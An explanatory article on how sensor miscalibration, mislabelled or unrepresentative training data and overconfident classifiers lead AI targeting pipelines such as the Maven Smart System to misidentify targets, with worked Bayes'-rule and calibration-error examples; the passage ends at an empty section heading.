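# How sensor errors, spoofing and miscalibrated training data lead AI targeting systems to misidentify targets

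## What an AI targeting pipeline does and what its probabilities mean

An AI targeting system is software that helps a military find, identify and choose things to attack. It takes in readings from cameras, radars, radio receivers and other sensors, marks objects that resemble targets, and passes the results to people or, in some designs, straight to a weapon. The system misidentifies an object when it labels a civilian truck a missile launcher, or a missile launcher a truck. Faulty or badly adjusted sensors and deliberate deception can cause both mistakes. Training data (the examples from which the software learned) can also cause them if the examples are wrong or differ from the scenes in which the military uses the software.

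The best-documented system in current use is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir for the US Department of Defense. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quoted Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. At that volume, a hypothetical 1% error rate would mean 130 strikes on the wrong target.

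### From a sensor reading to an approved strike

A *targeting pipeline* is the sequence of steps, carried out by software and people, that leads from a sensor reading to a decision about using force. US forces divide it into six steps and commonly call it a "kill chain". The first three columns of the table condense the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. The last column shows how people and software usually divide the work in a force that has software such as Maven, though this varies by unit and weapon.

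| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who usually does it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find | Sensor data from areas that commanders chose to watch | A detection: something here may be a target | Software flags objects; people decide where to look and what counts |
| Fix | The detection, plus a closer look from further sensors | A position and a label, often with a score | Software proposes the label; an analyst accepts or rejects it |
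| Track | The identified object and its position | A track: a continuous record of where the object goes | Mostly software; people redirect sensors |
| Target | The track, the available weapons, the legal and other restrictions | A ranked recommendation, then an approval or a refusal | Software ranks options; people check restrictions and decide |
| Engage | The approval and the chosen weapon | A last confirmation that the target is hostile, an order, an attack | People |
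| Assess | Sensor data from after the attack | A damage estimate, sometimes advice to strike again | Software sorts reports; analysts judge them |

The last column may be moving towards software. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg and described in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026).

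A detection gets its label in the fix step. A classifier, software that sorts objects into categories, takes the part of the image around the detection and computes a *confidence score* between 0 and 1 for each category, such as 0.83 for "missile launcher" and 0.12 for "fuel truck". If the highest score passes a cut-off that people set in advance, the software shows the label for that category. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through by a group that tracks civilian harm, applies the same mechanism to people. Its scoring system rates residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the opposing army and classifies everyone at seven or above as a member. One man scores exactly seven, and the analyst has three minutes to review the evidence. The story is advocacy, but it describes the mechanism accurately. A seven and a ten produce the same label, so anyone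 who later receives only the label cannot tell how far the score was above the cut-off.

The Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification: whether an object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of platform it is; and, where possible, what it intends to do. A computer-vision label such as "truck" mostly identifies the type, so even a correct label can leave open whose truck it is.

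The steps do not always run in order. If sensors lose a track, the crew may have to return to the fix step, or even to the find step. An armed drone that carries its own sensors can find and fix a target almost at once, and approval may then take much less time. This is faster, but the closer look meant to confirm the detection then comes from the same aircraft, and perhaps the same camera, that produced it.

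Before a strike is approved in the target step, staff check it against the rules of engagement, the law of war, an estimate of harm to civilians and a list of protected sites. The Air Force notes that this can be the longest step. Many of these checks depend on an earlier identification. A no-strike list, for example, protects a hospital only if someone has entered the hospital on it with the correct location. In *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, Johnson, Green and colleagues divided the six steps into 28 functions, ten of them in find and fix, and observed that a function can receive uncertain inputs and add uncertainty of its own.

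### What Maven does and does not do

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have software sort through drone video that analysts had no time to watch. The name now refers to two things. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes Maven's automated target recognition, the computer-vision models that find and label objects, from the Maven Smart System, the platform where people view those labels alongside other data. A wrong label on the platform's map may therefore have come from the models rather than the platform itself.

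The platform puts many sources on one map, including satellite and drone imagery, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. When a model finds a possible target in a live video feed, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen, and an analyst can confirm or correct the label. The user can then select the target and compare the time to strike, distance and fuel of nearby aircraft or other weapons, which an algorithm ranks. The user can order the strike and watch the result from the same screen.

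Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reported that commanders can also have Maven list targets by type (radar stations, missile batteries, senior commanders), rank them by strategic importance, and produce new lists once damage reports come in, all within minutes. Part of this work relies on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Palantir added Anthropic's model Claude to the system in late 2024. After a contract dispute in 2026, the Pentagon ordered its vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic went to court. CSIS, citing a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that a former Maven technology chief said such models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns over time. If some of those detections are false, the patterns will include them too.

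Use of Maven has grown fast. A Pentagon official quoted by Harper said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that it is in every US combatant command. CSIS also quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. These figures measure reach and speed. CSIS states that the speed need not reduce analytical rigour, but it gives no error rates to support this, and it does not say whether a confidence score appears beside the yellow box.

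By these accounts, Maven does not decide to attack, and a person is supposed to approve each strike. Klare writes that officers "supposedly" review every target, and he found it unclear whether AI played any part in the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab on the campaign's first day.

### Decision support and weapons that select targets

Software like Maven is a *decision-support system*, which analyses data and makes recommendations but leaves the decision to a person. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, sets out the Pentagon's categories of autonomy in weapons. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human input. An operator-supervised weapon can do the same while a person watches and can step in. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only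 the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected.

Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and attack radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. Whether a weapon meets that definition depends on how people use it as well as how it is built. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack.

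These categories come from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. In a 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the directive covers weapons but not the software that recommends targets to people. They consider this a serious gap because the software narrows the choices before a person sees them. In their illustrative case, an analyst receives a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm.

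Retired commanders tend to be more concerned with who controls the kill chain. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguished AI that supports the chain from AI that controls it, and said that what matters is whether commanders keep appropriate judgment over the use of force. The distinction is real but can become very small. Palantir representatives told Rozouvan in May 2026, for *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, that a military can automate parts of the company's platform until only one human approval remains between sensor and weapon. In one of their examples, the software sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot confirms the attack by releasing the missile. For misidentification, the practical difference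 between the two kinds of system is whether anyone has the time and information to catch a wrong label before the weapon arrives.

### Base rates, evidence and Bayes' rule

Confidence in a label should depend partly on the sensor reading behind it and partly on how common targets are. The *base rate* is the share of all observed objects that are targets. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of getting a reading from a target divided by the probability of getting the same reading from something else. Suppose the targets are launchers, and 80 of every 100 launchers produce a certain radar return, as do 10 of every 100 other vehicles. The likelihood ratio of that return is 80 divided by 10, or 8. A ratio of 1 means the reading doesn't help distinguish targets from other objects, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that the object is not a target.

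Bayes' rule combines the two. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false; a probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Prior odds are the odds before the reading, which come from the base rate, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. Write T for "this is a target" and E for the reading. Then

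P(T given E) = P(E given T) × P(T) / P(E)

P(not T given E) = P(E given not T) × P(not T) / P(E)

Dividing the upper line by the lower cancels P(E). The right side is then the prior odds, P(T) / P(not T), times the likelihood ratio, P(E given T) / P(E given not T).

At a depot where one vehicle in five is a launcher, the prior odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 4. A radar return with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises those odds to 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of about 67 percent. At a base where half the vehicles are launchers, the same return gives odds of 8 to 1, or about 89 percent, because the prior odds are higher, even though the radar performs identically in both places.

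Three more terms describe how accurately a pipeline labels targets. A *false target* is an object or person that the pipeline wrongly labels a target. A *missed target* is a real target that it fails to label. *Precision* is the share of labelled targets that are real. If the pipeline labels 50 vehicles as launchers and 40 of them are, its precision is 80 percent. Raising the cut-off on the confidence score generally removes some false targets and adds some missed ones. Precision doesn't count missed targets, so a pipeline can have high precision and still miss most of the real targets.

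In a hypothetical area with 10,000 vehicles, 100 are missile launchers and 9,900 are lorries, buses, cars and tractors. The base rate of launchers is 1 percent, and the prior odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 99. Sensors observe every vehicle once, and the pipeline labels each one as a launcher or not. A missed target is one of the 100 launchers that the pipeline fails to label, and a false target is one of the 9,900 other vehicles that it labels a launcher. No commander would know these totals in a real war, but the example fixes them so that the errors can be counted.

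### Two meanings of calibration

Engineers use "calibration" to mean two different things, and both matter in targeting. *Sensor calibration* adjusts an instrument so that its readings match the physical quantity or position it measures. A thermal camera with good sensor calibration shows 50 degrees when the surface is at 50 degrees. *Probability calibration* is the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. If a classifier is well calibrated, nine in ten of the labels it scores at 0.9 are right. This is measured over many labels, so a single wrong label at 0.9 does not disprove it. In a large batch of labels from a well-calibrated classifier, the precision will be close to the average score. An analyst can read a score as a probability only if the scores are well calibrated. The fictional resident's seven out of ten cannot be read that way unless somebody has checked how many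 people with that score really were fighters.

A well-calibrated classifier can still be useless. Since one in a hundred of the 10,000 vehicles is a launcher, a classifier that gave every vehicle a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help anyone tell the launchers from the other vehicles.

A fault in sensor calibration can make a classifier's probabilities wrong even if the classifier hasn't changed. Suppose that in the training data nine out of ten vehicles with an engine cover at 60 degrees or more were launchers, so the classifier learned to score such vehicles at 0.9. In the field, the camera drifts and reads ten degrees too high. Ordinary lorries at 52 degrees now register as 62 and also score 0.9, so far fewer than nine in ten of the vehicles with that score are launchers. Position errors can have a similar effect. If a radar and a camera give positions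 a few metres apart for the same object, software that combines their reports may assign one vehicle's radar return to its neighbour and wrongly raise the neighbour's score.

A classifier's bad scores do not affect the camera's readings. Even with a well-adjusted camera, a classifier can give bad scores if it learned from mislabelled or unrepresentative examples. A technician can test a thermal camera in a workshop against a surface of known temperature, but testing a classifier's scores requires finding out what a large number of the objects it labelled really were.

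## How errors in training data make a classifier's confidence wrong

Modern image classifiers are neural networks, whose outputs depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by running labelled example images through the network and repeatedly adjusting the weights to raise the score the network gives each image's recorded label. This process uses only the images and their labels, so if annotators recorded crane lorries as missile launchers, training pushes the network towards labelling crane lorries as launchers with a high score.

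### How a network computes its scores

For each category the network first computes a raw number, which can be positive or negative. A formula called *softmax* then converts the raw numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If z_k is the raw number for category k, then

score_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over all the categories. Take raw numbers of 2.8 for "missile launcher", 0.9 for "fuel truck" and 0 for "bus". Their exponentials are about 16.4, 2.5 and 1, which add up to 19.9, and dividing each by that total gives scores of 0.83, 0.12 and 0.05. These look like probabilities, but nothing in the formula compares them with how often the network is right. A combine harvester would also get three scores adding up to 1, because this classifier has no category for anything else.

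Training reduces a *loss*, which for each image is the negative logarithm of the score the network gives the recorded label. If an image of a launcher scores 0.83 for "missile launcher", its loss is 0.19. If the weights change so that all three raw numbers double, the network still chooses the same label, but the score rises to 0.97 and the loss falls to 0.03. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by pushing scores closer to 1, even after the network labels every training image correctly. Such high scores are justified on the training images because the network gets nearly all of them right, but they stay almost as high on new images, where it makes more mistakes.

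In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explained the overconfidence they found by noting that training can make a network's probabilities worse even as it becomes more accurate. In one training run, a 110-layer network's error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse. Bigger networks and networks trained with a weaker penalty on large weights were also worse calibrated, though the team did not claim to have proved causation. A network can therefore be overconfident even if its training data has no faults.

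### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To measure calibration, engineers run the classifier on a *test set*, labelled images that they kept out of training. They sort the resulting labels into bins by confidence score, often 15 bins of equal width. A *reliability diagram* plots the accuracy in each bin against the average score in that bin. A perfectly calibrated classifier gives points on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many labels each bin holds. *Expected calibration error*, or ECE, takes that into account and reduces the diagram to one number:

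**ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|**

Here Σ means adding up over all the bins, and b stands for each bin in turn. n_b is the number of labels in bin b, and N is the number in all bins. Accuracy_b is the share of labels in the bin that match the test set's recorded labels, and confidence_b is the average score in the bin. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts.

For example, a classifier produces 1,000 labels, which are grouped into three bins. The first bin has 600 labels with an average score of 0.95, and 90% of them are right. The second has 300 labels with an average score of 0.75, and 65% are right. The third has 100 labels with an average score of 0.55, and 55% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.06.

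ECE does not show whether scores are too high or too low, so many studies also report the average score minus the average accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident classifier. Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* that a small average can hide a large error in one group of labels, so some studies add the *maximum calibration error*, the gap in the worst bin.

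Targeting software usually has to find objects as well as name them, which makes its calibration harder to measure. A detector can draw hundreds of boxes on one image, each with its own score. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) describes the usual way to adapt ECE to detectors, which is to sort boxes rather than images into bins and count a box as right if it matches a recorded object. This version of ECE ignores missed targets, because a launcher that gets no box has no score. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which deals with detecting people in infrared drone images, shows that averaging over boxes and averaging over images can give different calibration errors for the same detector.

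On ordinary photographs, Guo and colleagues found that most networks had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10. Their 110-layer network had an ECE of 0.165 on photographs in 100 categories. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, was less accurate on the same photographs but had an ECE of 0.049. In all these tests, the training and test images came from the same source and the labels were presumably mostly right. A military system may be trained on images from a different source than those it has to classify in use, and many of its training labels may be wrong.

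### Wrong labels

A training set might have the same mix as the 10,000 vehicles of the running example, 100 launchers and 9,900 others. If annotators label all the launchers correctly but mark 2% of the other vehicles (198) as launchers, the set will have 298 vehicles labelled as launchers, only about a third of them correctly. Launchers will then appear to make up 2.98% of the set, almost three times their true share.

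How much this distorts a particular score depends on where the errors fall. If the 198 errors are scattered at random and a share q of the vehicles with a certain appearance really are launchers, a share q + 0.02 × (1 − q) will be labelled as launchers. For ordinary-looking vehicles, q might be 0.01, and a network that fits the labels will give them a score of 0.0298. For vehicles that look very much like launchers, q might be 0.9, and the score rises only to 0.902. Random errors therefore nearly triple the score in the first case but hardly change it in the second, so they would do little harm with a high cut-off.

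Errors that cluster are much worse. Suppose the 198 vehicles are all crane lorries of one model, and the annotators mislabelled every lorry of that model as a launcher. The network then learns to give that shape a launcher score near 1. Every such lorry in the field becomes a false target, and raising the cut-off to 0.95 won't remove these errors.

A test set with the same fault will not reveal either problem. Test sets often share the fault because the same annotators label all the images before engineers set some aside for testing. If the annotators recorded a crane lorry as a launcher and the network labels it "launcher" at 0.99, that counts as correct, because accuracy_b measures agreement with the recorded labels. With scattered errors, the average launcher score of 2.98% matches the 2.98% of test labels that are "launcher". In both cases the ECE can be close to zero. To find the fault,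 someone has to check what the vehicles really were, using a sharper image or a report from the ground. An adversary with access to the data could also plant such labels on purpose.

Some labels are uncertain rather than wrong. If three of five analysts think a blurred shape under a net is a launcher, many data sets will record only "launcher", which turns a 60% majority into a certainty. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) identifies this ambiguity as a neglected source of calibration error in fields such as medical imaging and automated driving. Such ambiguity seems at least as likely in images of vehicles whose crews are trying to hide them.

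### Class proportions unlike the field's

Launchers are rare, so a training set with realistic proportions would contain very few of them. Engineers often compensate by collecting roughly equal numbers of each class. This helps the network learn what a launcher looks like, but its confidence scores then reflect a much higher base rate of launchers than the real one.

In a training set that is half launchers, the prior odds are 1 to 1. A well-calibrated score of 0.9 means posterior odds of 9 to 1, so the image has a likelihood ratio of 9. In an area where 1% of vehicles are launchers, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and the same image gives posterior odds of 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. The network still outputs 0.9 because its weights reflect the proportions in the training set and nothing in the image corrects for the difference.

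This calculation assumes that launchers and other vehicles look the same in both places. If they do, anyone who knows the true base rate can calculate the right probability from the score. Nobody knows the base rate exactly in a war, but using even a rough estimate would be better than leaving the score at 0.9. Majumder (2024), in *Adversarial ML Radar Literature*, similarly recommends combining a radar classifier's evidence with prior information about the scene to reduce false alarms.

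### Missing views and missing vehicles

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. It can occur when class proportions change, or when the training images show a vehicle from only a few directions and the model must classify it from others. A launcher that is unmistakable from the side may look like just a long rectangle from above.

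In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured how much worse neural networks recognize vehicles at radar angles missing from their training data. The study used synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. The images showed 40 types of civilian vehicle at depression angles (how steeply the radar looks down) of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Shaya trained networks on every possible combination of one to three angles and tested them on the angles left out. Each network had 230 training images per vehicle type, regardless of how many angles the images covered.

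Networks trained at a single angle were right 83% to 89% of the time at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, since each angle then had fewer images. Shaya did not test whether many more images at every angle would help. Majumder argues that radar classifiers need labelled examples with diverse angles, noise and backgrounds, and that simply adding more samples is not always better.

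In a further experiment, having training images at the test angle for only some vehicle types made the network worse at recognising the rest. Thirty of the 40 types had such images and ten did not. With a gap of 45 degrees, the network recognised those ten types only 9% of the time, compared with 22% when no type had images at that angle. It labelled almost 90% of the vehicles from the ten types as one of the other 30; random guessing would have produced 75%. Shaya's explanation is that the network had come to treat the look of the angle itself as a clue to the label. The network still recognised the other 30 types fairly well, at 69%, so someone who tested only those would not have noticed the problem. Shaya calls the errors confident misidentifications, but the experiments report only the network's labels, not its confidence scores.

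In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, disclosed an Air Force test of an experimental target recognition program. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) also covered them. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right about 25% of the time, although its confidence was 90%. He blamed the people who had given it the wrong training data.

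If the 90% confidence and the 25% accuracy are averages over the same labels, the ECE was at least 0.65, which would be an extreme failure. ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so we cannot tell from the test which mattered most. Defense One does not give the number of images, the type of model, the sensors or the accuracy before the change, or explain how the program computed its confidence. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One described a test. The result is now five years old and comes from an experimental program, so it cannot be used to judge the accuracy of current systems such as Maven.

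### Synthetic images

Defense One also reports that gaps like these are hard to fill because few people can photograph a Russian or Chinese surface-to-air missile from every side, whereas a company building driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians. Developers increasingly use synthetic images, which software generates from real data. For radar, a program can compute the echoes from a 3D model of a vehicle.

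Shaya considers simulated images a possible way to fill missing angles but warns that they still differ from measured radar images. This could be especially harmful if only the rare class is simulated. Suppose all the launchers in a training set come from a simulator and all the lorries from a real radar. The network can then separate them by the simulator's smoother background, and it will do very well on a test set made the same way. Real launchers lack that background, so the network may give them low scores in the field and miss them. This is an inference, since Shaya did not train on simulated images. Shaya's finding about angles makes it plausible, because there too the network relied on a feature of the image collection instead of the vehicle.

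### Images from a faulty or different sensor

A sensor that was badly adjusted when it recorded the training images causes errors later, even if every sensor in the field is accurate. In the earlier thermal camera example, suppose that the camera read ten degrees too high during training but not in the field. The classifier learned to give a score of 0.9 to vehicles whose engine covers registered 60 degrees or more, but those covers were really at 50 degrees or more. When an accurate camera in the field measures a launcher's engine cover at 55 degrees, the classifier gives the launcher a low score and the system misses the target. Repairing the original camera would make the classifier's scores for that camera's images less accurate.

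Differences between two well-adjusted sensors can have the same effect. In *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report for the Air Force, the US National Academies warn that dirt on a sensor, or even a software update, can shift the data, and that models cannot reliably detect when their input is unlike the training data. Preprocessing can make matters worse, because many systems rescale each image using the average brightness of the training images. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues explain in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) that these averages no longer fit when the input changes, but no others are available in the field. They also cite EarthShift, a benchmark that tested eight models for satellite images on new regions, sensors and periods, and found that performance dropped by roughly 15% to 20%.

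### Test images too similar to the training images

A test can reveal such faults only if the test images differ from the training images in the way that field images will. MSTAR, which for more than 25 years has been the standard benchmark for recognising vehicles by radar, meets this condition poorly. Its images show ten types of military vehicle on a single grass field. Researchers train networks on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test them on images taken at 15 degrees.

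Shaya's network scored 99.1% on MSTAR. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle in the middle of every image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, and trained and tested the network again. It still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Researchers have known since 2004 that MSTAR's training and test images share background patterns that reveal the vehicle type. The newer and more varied benchmark that Shaya used for the angle experiments has the same weakness. With the vehicle removed, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

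When Shaya trained a network on two simple scenes and tested it on three cluttered ones, accuracy fell from 96.8% on the familiar scenes to 22.8% on the new ones. A network trained and tested with the background blanked out reached 30.8% on the new scenes, so misleading backgrounds explain only a small part of the drop.

Near-duplicate images also inflate test results. A radar that circles a parked lorry records many almost identical images. If engineers split them at random, near-copies of the training images end up in the test set. Shaya declined to make new random splits for this reason, but used the newer benchmark's standard split, which divides the images 70 to 30 at random.

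Calibration measured on such a test set will look much better than it is on new scenes. A network that is right 97% of the time on familiar scenes can have an average score of 0.97 and an ECE near zero. If its average score stayed at 0.97 on new scenes while its accuracy fell to 23%, the gap between them would be 0.74. The size of the gap therefore depends on whether scores fall along with accuracy, which other researchers have measured directly.

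### Whether confidence falls along with accuracy

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues made the first large comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They distorted test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. For an ordinary network sorting small photographs into ten categories, the median expected calibration error (ECE) across the distorted sets was 0.127, and in a quarter of the sets it was 0.288 or more. Adjusting the confidence scores beforehand on undistorted images helped, but it helped less as the distortion increased. Most of the methods they tried on handwritten digits also gave high confidence scores to images from a different data set that contained no digits.

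Lehmann and colleagues made the comparison for aerial and satellite images in August 2026. They used 16 networks, eight of them pretrained on images of the Earth and most of the others on everyday photographs. They kept each network's weights fixed and trained a small classifier on top of it to recognise types of scene, using four data sets. On unaltered images, the average accuracy was 0.84 and the expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.04. They then simulated three faults, including cloud, at five levels of severity. The heaviest cloud covered the whole image.

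| Simulated fault | Average accuracy, grade 3 | Average accuracy, grade 5 | ECE at grade 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud and shadow | 0.34 | 0.15 | Above 0.2 for 15 of the 16 networks |
| Sensor noise | 0.15 | 0.08 | Above 0.6 for 7 of the 16 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.47 | Below 0.2 for 13 of the 16 |

Scores fell much more slowly than accuracy. Under the heaviest cloud, the ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 depending on the network, and almost every network was overconfident. Averaged over the networks and faults, at least one image in ten got a wrong label with a score above 0.9. The 16 networks' calibration rankings on clear images and under cloud were almost unrelated, so good calibration on clear images did not predict good calibration under cloud.

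Networks pretrained on images of the Earth were more overconfident than those pretrained on photographs. Under grade 3 cloud, their average ECE was 0.40, compared with 0.24. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that these networks' internal representation of an image changes too little when the image degrades, so their confidence scores barely change either. The evidence for this is a correlation, and the two groups also differed in size and design. Calibration was worst when the team cut the training data to 1%, which matters for targets that few people have photographed.

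These figures are not estimates for a military system, because the faults were simulated, the task was to recognise scenes rather than vehicles, and fully retrained networks might behave differently. The direction of the error is better supported, because it was the same for three physically unrelated faults. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) found overconfidence in cloudy areas even among models that combine optical images with radar, though the paper's own method largely avoided it. Object detectors, however, may be either overconfident or underconfident in a new setting, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), and the error can differ between classes, object sizes and parts of the image.

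Developers seldom check for any of this. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers presenting models for satellite and aerial images, and none reported a measure of probability calibration. In those papers, the word "calibration" almost always referred to adjusting the sensor. For radar, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) still lists the mismatch between confidence and accuracy as a problem for future research.

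## Why a small calibration error can produce many false targets

A classifier can have an expected calibration error (ECE) close to zero and still label more false targets than real ones. ECE is an average over every object the classifier scores, and most of those objects are ordinary vehicles that correctly get low launcher scores. False targets come from the few vehicles that score above the cut-off, and how many of those are false depends heavily on how rare real targets are.

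### Rare targets

In the running example, sensors observe 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are missile launchers. If the pipeline detects 95% of the launchers and mislabels 1% of the other vehicles as launchers (a 1% false-alarm rate), it labels 95 launchers correctly but also mislabels 99 of the 9,900 other vehicles. Precision is 95 out of 194, or 49%, so slightly more than half of the launcher labels are wrong.

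If the false-alarm rate rises to 3%, the pipeline produces 297 false targets and precision falls to 24%, but overall accuracy falls only from 99% to 97%. Accuracy is a poor guide because software that never labelled anything a launcher would also be right 99% of the time.

The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates, always with 10,000 vehicles and a detection rate of 95%.

| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | False targets at a 1% false-alarm rate | Precision | False targets at a 3% false-alarm rate | Precision |
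| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 50 | 99% | 150 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 91% | 270 | 78% |
| 100 | 99 | 49% | 297 | 24% |
| 10 | 100 | 9% | 300 | 3% |

A very small calibration error can triple the false-alarm rate. Suppose the cut-off is a launcher score of 0.4 and the classifier starts out well calibrated, so that the 194 vehicles it labels as launchers have an average score of 0.49. Then the army changes cameras, and 198 crane lorries that used to score close to 0 now score just over 0.4. They all pass the cut-off, so the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 3%. But these lorries are only 2% of all vehicles and each score is wrong by 0.4, so the ECE of the launcher scores rises from 0 to 0.008. Most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested on ordinary photographs had an ECE at least five times as high.

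### Scores learned at the wrong base rate

Scores learned on balanced training data are too high where launchers are rare, and one formula corrects them. If s is a score that was well calibrated on balanced data and b is the base rate in the field, the probability that the vehicle is a launcher is

**p = s × b / (s × b + (1 − s) × (1 − b))**

With a base rate of 1 in 100, a score of 0.95 means a probability of about 16%.

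| Score learned on balanced data | Odds at that score | Probability when 1 vehicle in 100 is a launcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 8% |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 91% |

The last two scores differ by 0.009, but the lower one means an even chance and the higher one means near certainty. Bayes' rule multiplies odds, and a tiny change in a probability close to 1 is a large change in odds. ECE measures the gap in probability, so a network that outputs 0.999 when it should output 0.99 would be rated almost perfectly calibrated. Correcting scores for a low base rate therefore depends on the accuracy of the very highest scores, which are the ones that training tends to inflate.

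The correction is less sensitive to errors in the base rate itself. If staff believe that 2% of vehicles are launchers when only 1% are, they will read a score of 0.95 as a 28% chance that the vehicle is a launcher, instead of 16%. If they believe 0.5% are, they will read it as 9%.

### What context should do to a score

Analysts often make this kind of correction informally, by asking whether a label makes sense where it appeared. *Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (George, Banerjee and Moore, 2018), a paper funded by the US Missile Defense Agency, gives the example of a sensor that reports Russian bombers with 80% confidence, once over Kyiv and once over New York. An operator who accepted both reports would have to believe there was an 80% chance of bombers over New York. The operator could instead reject any report that seems implausible, but then the sensor would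 be of little use. George, Banerjee and Moore prefer to correct the scores, for example to 90% over Kyiv and 0.01% over New York.

Those figures are illustrative, but the probabilities they assume before the reading can be worked out. A score of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. If the sensor's software was trained on balanced data, the likelihood ratio of the reading is 4 in both cities. The corrected figures then follow if the probability of bombers before the reading was about 69% over Kyiv and about 1 in 40,000 over New York. The reading quadruples the odds in both places, but over New York they are still tiny.

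George and colleagues built a model that makes such corrections automatically, using records of which objects tend to appear together. In one test, a photograph showed a dog next to a blurred object, which they assumed the sensor had rated as equally likely to be another dog, a cat or a pair of skis. The probability of skis fell from 33% to 0.65% when the model treated the picture as an animal photograph, and rose to 64% when the model treated it as a sports photograph.

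The model makes large corrections only when the sensor reports high uncertainty. George and colleagues intended this, since a clear view of something surprising should count for more than expectations. But it works badly with an overconfident classifier, because a wrong label with a score of 0.99 would pass through almost unchanged. Context can also be out of date. An army that moves its launchers to a district where nobody expects them will benefit from the low probability the model assigns to launchers there.

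Another approach is to leave the conflict visible. *Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues, 2018) describes a fictional peacekeeping force that must choose a route through a city. Its model gives each probability an uncertainty score from 0 to 1, which is higher when less past data supports the probability. A camera at a market reports violence with high confidence, although attendance at the city's civic centres is normal. The two had almost never occurred together in 100 days of records, so the uncertainty about the route past the market rises from 0.02 to 0.48. A single corrected probability would hide how little data the model has on such days, which is a good reason for somebody to look at the footage.

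### Averages that hide the highest scores

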